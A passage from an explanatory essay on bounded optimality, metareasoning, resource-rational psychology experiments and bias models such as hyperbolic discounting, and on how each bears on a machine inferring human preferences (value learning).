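Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes many real decision makers, and that one can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but they object that Simon left the design fixed. One can use his theory to work out where the woman should set her aspiration level, but not whether she would do better to ask a friend who knows the area. Under bounded optimality, one compares both methods, along with any others she could carry out.

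### What a thought is worth

Full metalevel rationality is unattainable, but approximating it is useful. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes metareasoning as answering the question "how should I decide what to do?" and credits Russell and his colleague Eric Wefald with its central quantity, the value of a computation, which they defined in 1991 as the expected improvement in the final choice minus the cost of the thinking.

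Take a woman whose electricity tariff is worth 5 to her. A new tariff might suit her better, depending on when she uses power. Her belief about its worth, $B$, is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 3. If she doesn't think about it, she stays where she is and gets 5. If she goes through last year's bills, she will learn $B$ exactly and can take whichever tariff is better. With $z = (5-4)/3$, the gain she can expect is

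$$\mathbb{E}[\max(5,B)] - 5 = 3\,\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big] \approx 0.76$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left. There is a 37 per cent chance that the new tariff is better, and when it is, it is better by about 2.06 on average. Multiplying the two gives 0.76.

She should get the bills out only if the evening's work costs her less than 0.76. If it costs more, she should keep her old tariff, even though she knows there is more than a one-in-three chance that the new one is better. If she were surer about the new tariff, with a standard deviation of 1, checking the bills would be worth only 0.08 to her, because it would rarely change her mind.

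In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) applied this idea to the board game Othello. Their program estimated the value of each further search step as if it were the last before moving, and took the most valuable steps first. It soundly beat alpha-beta, the standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula, so the difference came from choosing which positions to examine.

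### Why one step is not enough

Russell and Wefald also showed that treating each step as the last does not work in general. Suppose a Go program is choosing between two moves. The first is known to win 70 per cent of simulated games. The program has never simulated the second, whose winning rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so it estimates that rate at 50 per cent. One simulated win would raise the estimate to 67 per cent, still below 70. No single simulation can change the program's choice, so a program that looks only one step ahead assigns further simulation zero value and stops.

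Two wins in a row would raise the estimate to 75 per cent. This happens one time in three and improves the choice by 0.05, an expected gain of about 0.017. The program runs the second simulation only if it wins the first, so it runs 1.5 on average. Each simulation lowers utility by 0.005, so the average reduction is 0.0075, less than half of the expected gain.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, therefore treated the whole course of deliberation as one problem, a *metalevel decision problem*. Its states are the results of the computations so far. In each state, the program can run another computation at a cost of $c$, or stop and take the option with the best estimate. The value of a policy $\pi$ for thinking is then

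$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[-c\,N + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations, $S_N$ is the state in which it stops, and $\mu_i$ is its estimate for option $i$ in that state.

This formulation limits how many simulations are worth running. In the Go example, knowing the second move's winning rate exactly would be worth 0.045, so if each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, the best policy runs no more than nine on average. A theorem in the paper implies that it never runs more than 39. Hay and colleagues also proved that whenever the one-step rule calls for more computation, so does the best policy, which means the rule can err only by stopping too early.

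The average limit does not hold for every decision. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If a success and a failure cancel out, the program is back where it started, and continuing is as worthwhile as before. A long enough run of such results can make it compute for longer than the decision is worth, even though continuing was right at every point. An observer should therefore be slow to call someone irrational for dithering.

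Solving a metalevel problem exactly usually takes too much computation. Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of steps ahead but only along one option at a time. In simulations with 25 options, it did significantly better than the one-step rule and the other methods they tried. Go programs of the time used a method from the theory of slot machines, where every trial costs money. That theory leads a program to simulate moves that look bad less often, although a simulated loss does no harm, and it has no rule for when to stop. A modified version of the Go program Pachi, which estimated the value of simulations for its first move and saved unused ones for later turns, won up to 64 per cent of its games against the slot-machine method on a small board.

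### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality for a machine $M$, the finite set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs it can run, and a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments, each with a probability. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected value of what happens when program $l$ runs on $M$, with the effects of every delay included. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

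Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over every possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, including rules that $M$ could never carry out in time.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them would get the best results in chess tournaments, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify one. The definition of bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists but gives no way to find it.

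Limits on the program can also change what counts as good behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. But if the players have limited memory, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Abraham Neyman stated this theorem in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved it in 1994. Russell and Subramanian count it as a result about bounded optimality, since the players in effect choose programs instead of moves.

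Their own proofs use a much simpler machine with several decision procedures, each with a running time $t$ and a quality $q$. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by $c$, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q - ct$. If a deadline may arrive at any moment, it can be better to run a quick procedure before a slower one, so that an answer is ready if the deadline arrives before the slower one finishes. They simulated a machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

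Exact optimality is too strict for larger problems, so the paper also defines a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program $l$ meets it if there is some constant $k$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and all environments above some level of complexity $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\geq\; V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times faster, and $V^*$ is the program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$. Such a program is basically sound and only needs a faster computer.

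The paper's main result on this standard is that a single program can do at least as well under any deadline as a program designed for that deadline, if it runs on a machine four times as fast. The single program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose another program answers at time $t$, and let $D$ be the first deadline in the list no earlier than $t$, so that $D$ is less than $2t$. The best program for deadline $D$ has at least as much time as the other program, so its answer is at least as good. All the programs up to and including that one take at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + D$ seconds, which is less than $2D$ and therefore less than $4t$, so on a machine four times as fast they finish before $t$.

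For example, suppose the three available procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds on the original machine and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The combined program runs nothing for the one-second deadline, the first procedure for the two-second deadline, the first again for the four-second deadline, and the third for the eight-second deadline. On the fast machine, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, an optimal program on the original machine runs the first procedure and then the second, reaching quality 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven.

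The combined program still needs a stopping criterion. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If the value of a result instead falls steadily with time, the designer has to include Simon's aspiration level as one component of the program.

### What an observer gains

Value learning can use this theory as a model of human behavior. For each reward function the woman might have, the observer works out which program would serve it best on a brain like hers and predicts what that program would do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) applies the metareasoning formula to people in a similar way. The next section covers the experiments.

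Suppose the new tariff would be worth 8 to the woman, but she stays with the old one. Noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ gives this mistake a probability of about 5 per cent, so an observer who assumes that model and sees her stay year after year becomes convinced that the old tariff suits her better. Metareasoning predicts that if avoiding an evening with the bills is worth more than 0.76 to her, she will stay every year whatever the new tariff is worth, so her staying is no evidence of its value. If she goes through the bills and still stays, the new tariff must be worth less than 5 to her. The observer therefore has to watch what she looks into as well as what she picks. This also shows a machine observer how to help, since it can read a year of bills in a second and do the sums for her.

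The two models also make different predictions about what happens when the alternatives change. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and checking either lowers the final payoff by 0.2. If the only fallback is worth −2, it is best to check the first option, and a person who does so chooses the two options equally often. If the fallback is worth 1, it is best to check the second option first, and she chooses it twice as often as the other. Under Luce's rule, on which noisy rationality rests, that ratio can't change.

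### The unknown machine

An engineer who applies the theory to a mail sorter knows its processor, its programs and how often letters arrive, but nobody has a comparable description of a person. An observer who can choose that description freely can make any behaviour look optimal. Suppose the observer assumes that the woman's brain can run only the program it is running. That program is then the best available to her under every possible reward function, so the observer can learn nothing from her behaviour about what she wants. This is the no-free-lunch result of the previous section, with an unknown machine in place of the unknown planner. Assumptions about how much time or effort thinking takes can cause the same problem less obviously, since a large enough amount will explain any missed opportunity.

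Independent measurements of memory, speed and attention would narrow the choice, but these capacities may change. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can alter some of the limits on thinking, so people partly choose their own limits. Russell and Subramanian saw a similar difficulty with agents that learn. If an agent's program is too small for its environment, it may have no stable best version, and the agent would have to keep rewriting it.

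The looser standard doesn't help the observer either. On the original machine, the combined program described above has only its answer of quality 0.2 until 11 seconds have passed, whereas the best program has an answer of quality 0.5 after seven seconds. A designer can make up for that difference by buying a faster computer, but an observer who wants to predict what a person will do at eight seconds needs to know which of the two programs she is running.

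The environment is just as uncertain, and here the theory could lead a machine to infer the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that metareasoning and related theories might show many biases to be the best use of limited computation in some set of environments, perhaps the ancestral one. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, "which is certainly not the case". A strong desire for sugar presumably helped people to survive when food was scarce. An observer who infers the walker's goals from what her habits are best suited to achieve may therefore conclude that she should have the doughnut, even if she is trying to give up doughnuts.

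A defender of the theory could reply that people also learn during their lives from rewards they feel, so the relevant environment is the one she grew up in. That would bring the inferred goal closer to hers. But the observer would then have to separate her learned habits from her inherited ones, and watching her walk into the shop doesn't show whether that habit was learned or inherited.

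## Resource rationality: human thinking as a good use of limited effort

To apply bounded optimality to a person, an observer needs a description of her mental capacities, which psychologists have tried to provide through experiments. Tom Griffiths and Falk Lieder were both in Berkeley's psychology department when Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) published an early version of this approach in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*. They wanted a level of explanation between the problem a mind has to solve and the procedure it uses to solve it. Their theory, *resource rationality*, is that people make near-optimal use of limited mental resources. If that is right, many apparent errors come from saving effort for more valuable uses, and an observer who knows how valuable that effort is can allow for them.

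### From a problem to a mental strategy

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a five-step method. Researchers state the problem some part of the mind has to solve. They propose which mental operations it could use and how much effort each one takes. They work out which strategy built from those operations best balances accuracy and effort, then compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise their assumptions and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

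The third step uses this formula:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)]$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of strategies that the brain $B$ can carry out, and $u$ is the value of the resulting decision. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes ($t_h$), which mental resources it uses ($\rho$), and what those resources would be worth if used for something else ($\lambda$). Bounded optimality ranks whole programs over a lifetime, but Lieder and Griffiths assume that a life divides into episodes so that they can look for the best strategy for one decision at a time.

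A second version of the formula replaces the true environment with what the person has learned about it. A walker who has only seen the café closed can have an excellent strategy for the town as she knows it and still miss a better breakfast at the café.

People don't have to solve this formula in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the optimisation, and that people often use a simple rule, or *heuristic*, from day to day. They give several examples of behaviour that looks careless if one ignores the effort of thinking. For instance, some people don't spend less as their bank balance falls, although they could check it for free. If attention is scarce, this does not show that they are indifferent to debt.

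Lieder and Griffiths regard *computational rationality* as a variation on the same principle. Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh developed it to explain behaviour, and Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum have promoted it as common ground between psychology and AI. Horvitz, like Russell, had worked on reasoning under limited resources in the 1980s. The choice of name matters little for value learning, because under either one a machine that is trying to learn what someone wants needs a list of her mental operations and the time and effort each one takes.

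### Adjustments that stop early

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. When the people then estimated how many there were, their answers were biased towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman explained this *anchoring bias* by saying that people start from the number they have been thinking about and don't adjust it far enough.

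*Pause before action* describes Lieder's model of anchoring, in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to her current estimate. She is more likely to accept the change the more probable the new value is and the less probable the old one. Each change takes time, so at some point another one isn't worth making, even if her estimate is still off.

Suppose a woman is guessing when a bus will leave, and her first guess is typically off by 12 minutes. She can adjust her guess repeatedly, and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error on average. She loses 10 points for every minute of error and 30 points for every second she spends adjusting. Each adjustment takes a quarter of a second, so she loses 7.5 points by making it. The first adjustment saves her 30 points through greater accuracy and the fifth saves 9.5, but a sixth would save only 7.1. She should therefore make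 five, which remove 76 per cent of her initial error. If she lost twice as many points per second, she should make three, which remove 58 per cent. She doesn't know how large her error is on a given day, so she makes the same number of adjustments every time, and her remaining error is proportional to her initial error.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested these predictions online with a task much like this one. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten examples of past departures, and the time at which a commuter reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline to predict when he would leave. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others both penalties or neither applied. In the first experiment they began from their own guess. In the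 second, they first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a time the experimenters supplied. The table gives the average distance they moved from the starting point towards the correct answer.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own starting guess (24 people) | Supplied starting point (43 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
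| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were heavily penalised and less when taking time was heavily penalised. Their predictions were also about two minutes later on average when the supplied starting point was late than when it was early. For the second experiment, the percentages above imply that heavier penalties for errors raised adjustment from about 27 to 38 per cent, although the paper's text gives a smaller rise, from 31 to 34.

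The differences between conditions are better evidence for the theory than the percentages. Nobody can foresee whether a particular bus will be two minutes late or ten, so even the best possible forecaster would overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones, and would seem to adjust too little. Lieder and colleagues also tested only two levels of each cost, so they couldn't tell whether people tune their effort finely or switch between a fast and a slow way of guessing.

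In the third row of the table, taking longer lost points but errors did not, so someone who cared only about points would have clicked at once without thinking. People still moved a fifth of the way to the right answer, perhaps because they wanted to be right. If so, the experimenters' scoring left out one of their preferences, and an observer who treated points as their whole reward function would have misjudged how they think.

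*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move away from an anchor in one direction. This is a problem for the traditional account, in which people start at the anchor and move steadily towards the answer. It is less of a problem for Lieder's model, because each small change people consider in that model can go either way. But the model still requires people to start near the anchor and take time to move away from it.

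### Deciding how far to look ahead

People have more ways to save effort when planning, because they can choose which possibilities to consider as well as how many. Psychologists at Princeton, including Griffiths, made these choices observable with a game in which a cartoon spider crosses a web in three moves. Each of 16 places on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, the player can click on a place to reveal its value, but then has to wait three seconds before clicking again. The clicks represent thoughts, and the wait represents the effort of thinking.

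The psychologists treated planning as a metalevel decision problem, like those in the previous section, and calculated the best clicking strategy. In the first experiment, the 95 players averaged 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned and 0.92 points less than the best strategy could have earned with the same number of clicks. They clicked on whichever path looked most promising 82 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for random clicks. The optimal model gave the best predictions for 45 players, and some version of a simple rule, "explore the most promising path", did so for another 41. That rule is nearly optimal in the web they were exploring.

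To distinguish a fixed habit from a flexible strategy, the next experiment gave three groups, 298 people in all, webs with different patterns of reward. When the large gains and losses were all on the first move, people compared first moves. When the large amounts were all at the end, people followed one path straight to its end before looking at another. A third experiment let 291 people click anywhere. When the largest amounts were on the last move, they were most likely to look there first, as the optimal model predicts. Across all the experiments, the optimal model predicted people's behavior better than flexible combinations of known heuristics in seven of eight environments. The one-step rule, which takes less computation and treats every thought as the last, generally predicted their behavior badly.

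People also had a consistent bias towards starting from the spider and working outwards, even when every position had the same spread of rewards. In 92 per cent of their clicks, they had already revealed the preceding position, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal model. The psychologists suggested that thinking about steps out of order takes extra effort. This bias did the players little harm, but the game also made planning easier by keeping every revealed number on the screen, so they didn't have to remember anything, and by giving them plenty of practice with immediate feedback. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that people also match their effort to its benefits in chess, which they play by choice and where they have to work out the possibilities for themselves.

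### Leaving things off the map

Someone can also save effort by planning with a simpler picture of the world. A cyclist's map leaves out motorways and a driver's map leaves out footpaths, and Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people draw mental maps in the same way. They call a simplified picture a *construal*, written $c$, and define its value as

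$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the simplified picture, $U(\pi_c)$ is what that plan achieves in the real world, and $C(c)$ is the number of things the picture includes.

Suppose a walker values a trouble-free trip across town at 10. Failing to plan for a closed bridge would delay her and lower that value by 6, and failing to plan for a street market would lower it by 0.5. There are also roadworks on a street she would never use. Keeping each obstacle in mind takes effort, which lowers the value by 1. The trip is worth 3.5 if she ignores all three, 8.5 if she remembers only the bridge, 8 if she also remembers the market, and 7 if she remembers all three. She should therefore remember only the bridge, even though she will then walk into the market. An observer who assumes that she planned with a full map might wrongly conclude that she enjoys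 markets.

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes, each containing seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported far more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the formula than of the others. Because people can be wrong about what they noticed, a further experiment tested memory directly. In it, 78 people saw the obstacles only before they started moving, and afterwards picked which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, so nearness to the route couldn't explain the results. People tended to remember the obstacles that were worth including according to the formula. Ho and colleagues also combined the formula in one model with ten other predictors, based on rival theories of planning and on visual features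 of the maze. Removing the formula harmed the model's predictions more than removing any other predictor.

These experiments don't explain how people find a good simplification. People seemingly have to consider an obstacle before they can know it is irrelevant, but the simplification is supposed to save them that effort. Ho and colleagues leave this question open and test only whether the simplifications people use look like optimal choices.

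### From traces of thought to preferences

In all these laboratory studies, the experimenters chose the rewards and predicted how people would think. A machine that helps someone must instead infer what she finds rewarding from how she thinks. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent AI safety proposals have adopted resource rationality for this purpose because the people whom machines should serve have limited cognitive abilities and perhaps not even rational preferences.

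Final choices contain little information about how someone reached them. In the spider's web there are eight possible sequences of moves, but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks. A machine that observes some trace of the thinking, such as these clicks, can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well.

Response time is the easiest trace to collect. In the standard *drift-diffusion* model, evidence for one option over another builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. Let $v$ be the average rate at which the evidence favours the option she prefers, which the observer takes to be the difference in value, and let $a$ be the amount of evidence she requires. With noise of a standard size, the probability $p$ that she picks the option she prefers and her average decision time $T$ are

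$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is noisy rationality again, with $2a$ as the rationality parameter. Suppose two women each choose doughnuts over croissants 88 per cent of the time. From their choices alone, an observer can infer only that $av = 1$ for each. If the first takes 0.76 seconds on average, then $a = 1$ and $v = 1$. If the second takes 3.05 seconds, then $a = 2$ and $v = 0.5$, so she is twice as careful as the first and her preference is half as strong.

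Decision time alone does not show how strong a preference is. Someone who is half as attentive gathers evidence at half the rate, which looks the same as a preference half as strong. A very quick choice may come from habit rather than a strong preference. People also depart from the optimal version of the model, in which the threshold maximises reward per second. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people judging simple images gathered more evidence than was worth their time. A machine that assumed the optimal threshold would mistake this caution for a weak preference.

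Eye movements can provide evidence of how much a person likes the options she rejects. Ho and Griffiths describe a model of people choosing one of three snacks while a camera tracks their gaze. In the model, each moment spent looking at a snack gives the person a noisy estimate of how much she would like it, and she decides where to look next by weighing the benefit of another estimate against the effort of getting it. The model explains why people look longer at the snacks they value more, because the final decision depends on those. An observer can use the model in reverse to infer preferences from gaze. If a person takes the doughnut after glancing back and forth between it and the croissant, and barely looks at the muffin, the croissant is probably her second choice. The observer would still have to allow for other things that attract the eye, such as bright packaging.

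An observer can also learn from mistakes people make partway through a plan, provided its model allows them to start acting before they have finished planning. Suppose a woman in a park walks up to a locked gate. She wants to reach either the pond beside the gate or the café beyond it, and two observers consider these equally likely. Both assume that anyone who wants the pond would come this way. The first observer assumes that people heading for the café plan their whole route and that only 5 in 100 would mistakenly walk to the gate, so it concludes with 95 per cent confidence that she wants the pond. The second assumes that half of the people heading for the café plan only as far as the gate, which lowers the probability of the pond to 66 per cent. If she then turns back without stopping at the pond, the second observer can explain that she wanted the café and hadn't planned past the gate,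 while the first has to treat her whole walk as a series of slips.

An observer may also try to infer how far ahead someone usually looks, in effect estimating her computational budget. Suppose a game has known scores, and one path gains 5 points and then loses 10, while the other loses 1 and then gains 8. A player who looks one move ahead prefers the first path, and one who looks two moves ahead prefers the second. If each type follows its preference 90 per cent of the time and she takes the first path three times, the odds that she looks only one move ahead rise by a factor of 729. Someone who looks only one move ahead would also go into the doughnut shop whenever she passed it, because the first block towards the café takes effort and brings no immediate reward, so her visits would not be evidence that she likes the café less.

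But the observer measured her budget in a game and then applied it to her choice of breakfast. The experiments with the spider's web suggest that this is risky, since people who faced different patterns of reward looked ahead in different ways. A better observer would infer how much effort thinking takes her, which may be more stable, and use that to work out how far ahead it is worth looking in each new situation.

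A machine that accounts for the effort of thinking can also help in other ways. Ho and Griffiths suggest that an assistive robot could rearrange the setting in which people make a decision so that they use their mental resources better. For example, it could put the few most important facts where people will see them, even if it can't reliably predict what they will choose.

### Objections to the theory

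As the previous section showed, a theorist who can freely choose how much effort each kind of thinking takes can explain any behaviour. The fifth step of the method creates this risk, because researchers who find a mismatch between the model and people's behaviour revise their assumptions about people's mental resources. For example, the suggestion that people find it tiring to plan out of order could well be true, but the data that prompted it can't also be used to test it.

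Lieder and Griffiths answer that their theory is a "methodological device" for turning assumptions into exact predictions, and that it's too early to know how resource-rational people are. One commentator on their paper found that it sometimes moves from describing a method to claiming that people really are resource-rational. Value learning needs that claim, or something close to it, because a machine that relies on the theory will misinterpret people's behaviour if they don't fit it. The better defence is that researchers can fix some of the costs in advance. Lieder and colleagues set the cost of each second in the bus experiment, and Ho and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting data. Outside the laboratory, a machine has neither advantage and has to estimate the costs and the preferences together.

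Some behaviour is hard to explain as a way to save effort. Other commentators pointed to belief polarisation, in which evidence against a belief central to people's identity makes them hold it more strongly. They cited a 1956 study of a cult whose predicted date for the end of the world had passed. Too little thought could explain why a belief barely changes, but not why it grows stronger. A theorist could add the comfort of the belief to the person's reward function, but the machine would then have to infer whether she wants comfort or the truth.

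Another objection is that optimal strategies are too hard to find. Even the small web with 16 hidden rewards creates a planning problem with more than four billion states. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution and learning do the searching, but *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem this leaves to evolution, when stated formally, is also intractable. Lieder and Griffiths accept that the processes of adaptation are limited too, so they don't expect anyone's heuristics to be perfect. A machine faces a more practical difficulty, because it has to work out the best strategy for every reward function the person might have, and then allow for her using a slightly worse one.

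The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues would drop the search for an optimum. Their theory of *ecological rationality* holds that people rely on simple rules that work because they fit the structure of a particular environment. One such rule, take-the-best, compares options on the most important point and considers the next most important only if there is a tie. The intractability proof applies to this approach too, because evolution would also have to find a good collection of simple rules.

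The two theories predict much of the same behavior. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* used an automatic method to derive resource-rational strategies for a wide range of gambles, and tested its predictions on more than 2,300 people. The method rediscovered take-the-best without having it built in, along with a more laborious rule that weighs all the information. Resource rationality can therefore predict when people will switch from one heuristic to another, which a list of heuristics does not.

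Ecological rationality still matters to an observer inferring what people value, because people may choose without considering every feature of their options. Suppose a woman chooses between two flats by take-the-best. She compares rent first and, because the rents differ, stops there, taking a flat at £800 a month over one at £850 with a balcony. A machine that assumes she weighed everything will infer that a balcony is worth less than £50 a month to her, but her choice contains no information about that because she never considered the balcony.

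## Models of particular biases and false beliefs

Instead of deriving people's mistakes from the effort of thinking, a designer can add a bias that psychologists have already described, such as giving in to temptation, to the human model. She leaves the strength of the bias unknown, and the machine infers it jointly with the reward function from the person's behaviour. An estimate close to zero is evidence against the bias, and the model then treats the person as roughly noisily rational.

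*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) covers how to infer the preferences of people who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs. Its example is someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't. A machine can predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. Evans was at Oxford and his co-authors were at Stanford, so the paper did not come from Russell's group, but the Future of Life Institute funded both their work and Russell's 2015 project. CHAI's publication list includes the related book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*.

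### Temptation as a discount on the future

Suppose someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. *Hyperbolic discounting* models this kind of reversal. A reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ measures how steeply she discounts. With $k = 1$ per day, tomorrow's $110 counts as $55, while the two distant sums count as $3.44 and $3.23. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for each day of waiting would never switch, because the ratio between the two discounted values would stay the same as the dates approached.

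Suppose the walker values the doughnuts at 4 and the café at 6, with $k = 0.5$ per block, ignoring any disutility from walking. Ten blocks before the doughnut shop, the discounted value of the doughnuts is $4/6 = 0.67$ and that of the café, two blocks further on, is $6/7 = 0.86$, so she heads for the café. Two blocks from the shop, the two values are equal. At the shop's door, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café 3, so she goes in.

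Her route depends on whether she foresees this change in her preferences. A *naive* planner assumes that she will rank her options later as she ranks them now, so she takes the direct route past the shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* planner knows that she would give in. If a detour well away from the shop adds two blocks, the café is worth $6/8 = 0.75$ to her at the outset, which is still more than the 0.67 for the doughnuts, so she takes the detour. If it adds more than four blocks, she prefers at the outset to head straight for the doughnuts.

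Evans and colleagues built both planners into noisy rationality. In the report's notation, a person who imagines herself in state $s$ after a delay of $d$ expects to choose action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s,d) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}(a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}(a')\big]$$

Here $U$ is her reward function and $a'$ is the action she expects to take next. The naive planner draws $a'$ from $P(\cdot \mid s', d+1)$, as though the delay would still apply when she reached $s'$. The sophisticated planner draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', 0)$, which is how both planners choose once they reach $s'$.

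To allow for false beliefs, the model also gives the person a probability for each way the world might be, such as the café being open or shut. She revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule when she sees something relevant, and averages expected value over them. The observer starts with a joint prior over her rewards, her beliefs, $k$, $\beta$, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or not a discounter, and updates it on her actions. Evans and colleagues wrote each kind of person as a short program that makes random choices, in a language whose software can infer from the choices which settings probably produced them. A designer can therefore add another bias by editing the program, without deriving a new method of inference.

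### Alice, Beth and the human judges

Evans and colleagues tried this on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is close to the starting point and the other is beside the shortest route to the café. Alice takes that route but stops at the second branch. If the two branches are equally good, this is a mistake whatever she prefers, because she could have had doughnuts sooner or kept going to the café. The program infers that either she chooses very erratically or she is naive and prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated planner would.

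In a third case, the program is given data on one person who eats doughnuts on two outings and takes Beth's long route to the café on another. It assigns a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and can explain the long walk only as noise.

People judged the same routes in three experiments. In the first, 120 people had already seen the diner go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, for example that Alice might not have known the nearer branch was open, or might have liked the other one better. The program's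 three most plausible kinds of explanation matched theirs. In the third, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54 per cent thought that the diner preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of seven points either way, so this result is consistent with an even split.

These results show that the program interprets behaviour much as onlookers do. They can't show that either interpretation is right, because Alice is fictional and has no real preferences to check. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Their model also assumes that the undiscounted values are what the person really wants, which the data can't justify. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

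The walker passes only one shop, so her route doesn't show whether she prefers doughnuts or was tempted. Repeated visits don't help if temptation makes them as likely as preference would. But the machine can offer to order her breakfast the evening before, when both options are far away and the smell of frying tempts her less. Suppose that either kind of walker orders her real favourite on nine evenings out of ten. A single order for the café then raises the probability that she prefers it from 50 to 90 per cent. The true rate may be lower than nine in ten, because in the formula above distance also shrinks the gap between the options, so a noisy chooser makes more mistakes. A detour around the shop is also evidence that she prefers the café, since a doughnut lover has no reason to avoid the shop. The machine can also tell her the café's opening hours, in case she thought it was shut. If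 she did, her route should change at once, whereas the news would have little effect on someone who is tempted.

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) models a team made up of a hyperbolic discounter and a machine that doesn't know how steeply the person discounts. Hyperbolic discounting is hard to handle with standard planning methods, which assume a constant rate, but the hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of constant-rate curves, with weights given by a simple formula. In the simulations, people whose discount parameter is 2 or more take the inconsistent route. Those at 0.5 or less discount so gently that they agree with the machine's own plan, and the machine can therefore learn that its partner has no bias to correct.

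### Wrong beliefs about how things work

A hotel guest turns the shower tap in the direction that makes the water hotter at home, and here it makes the water colder. An observer who assumes that she understands the tap will infer that she likes cold showers. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a Berkeley paper, model people like her as choosing sensibly by the wrong rules. The value she gives to an action is

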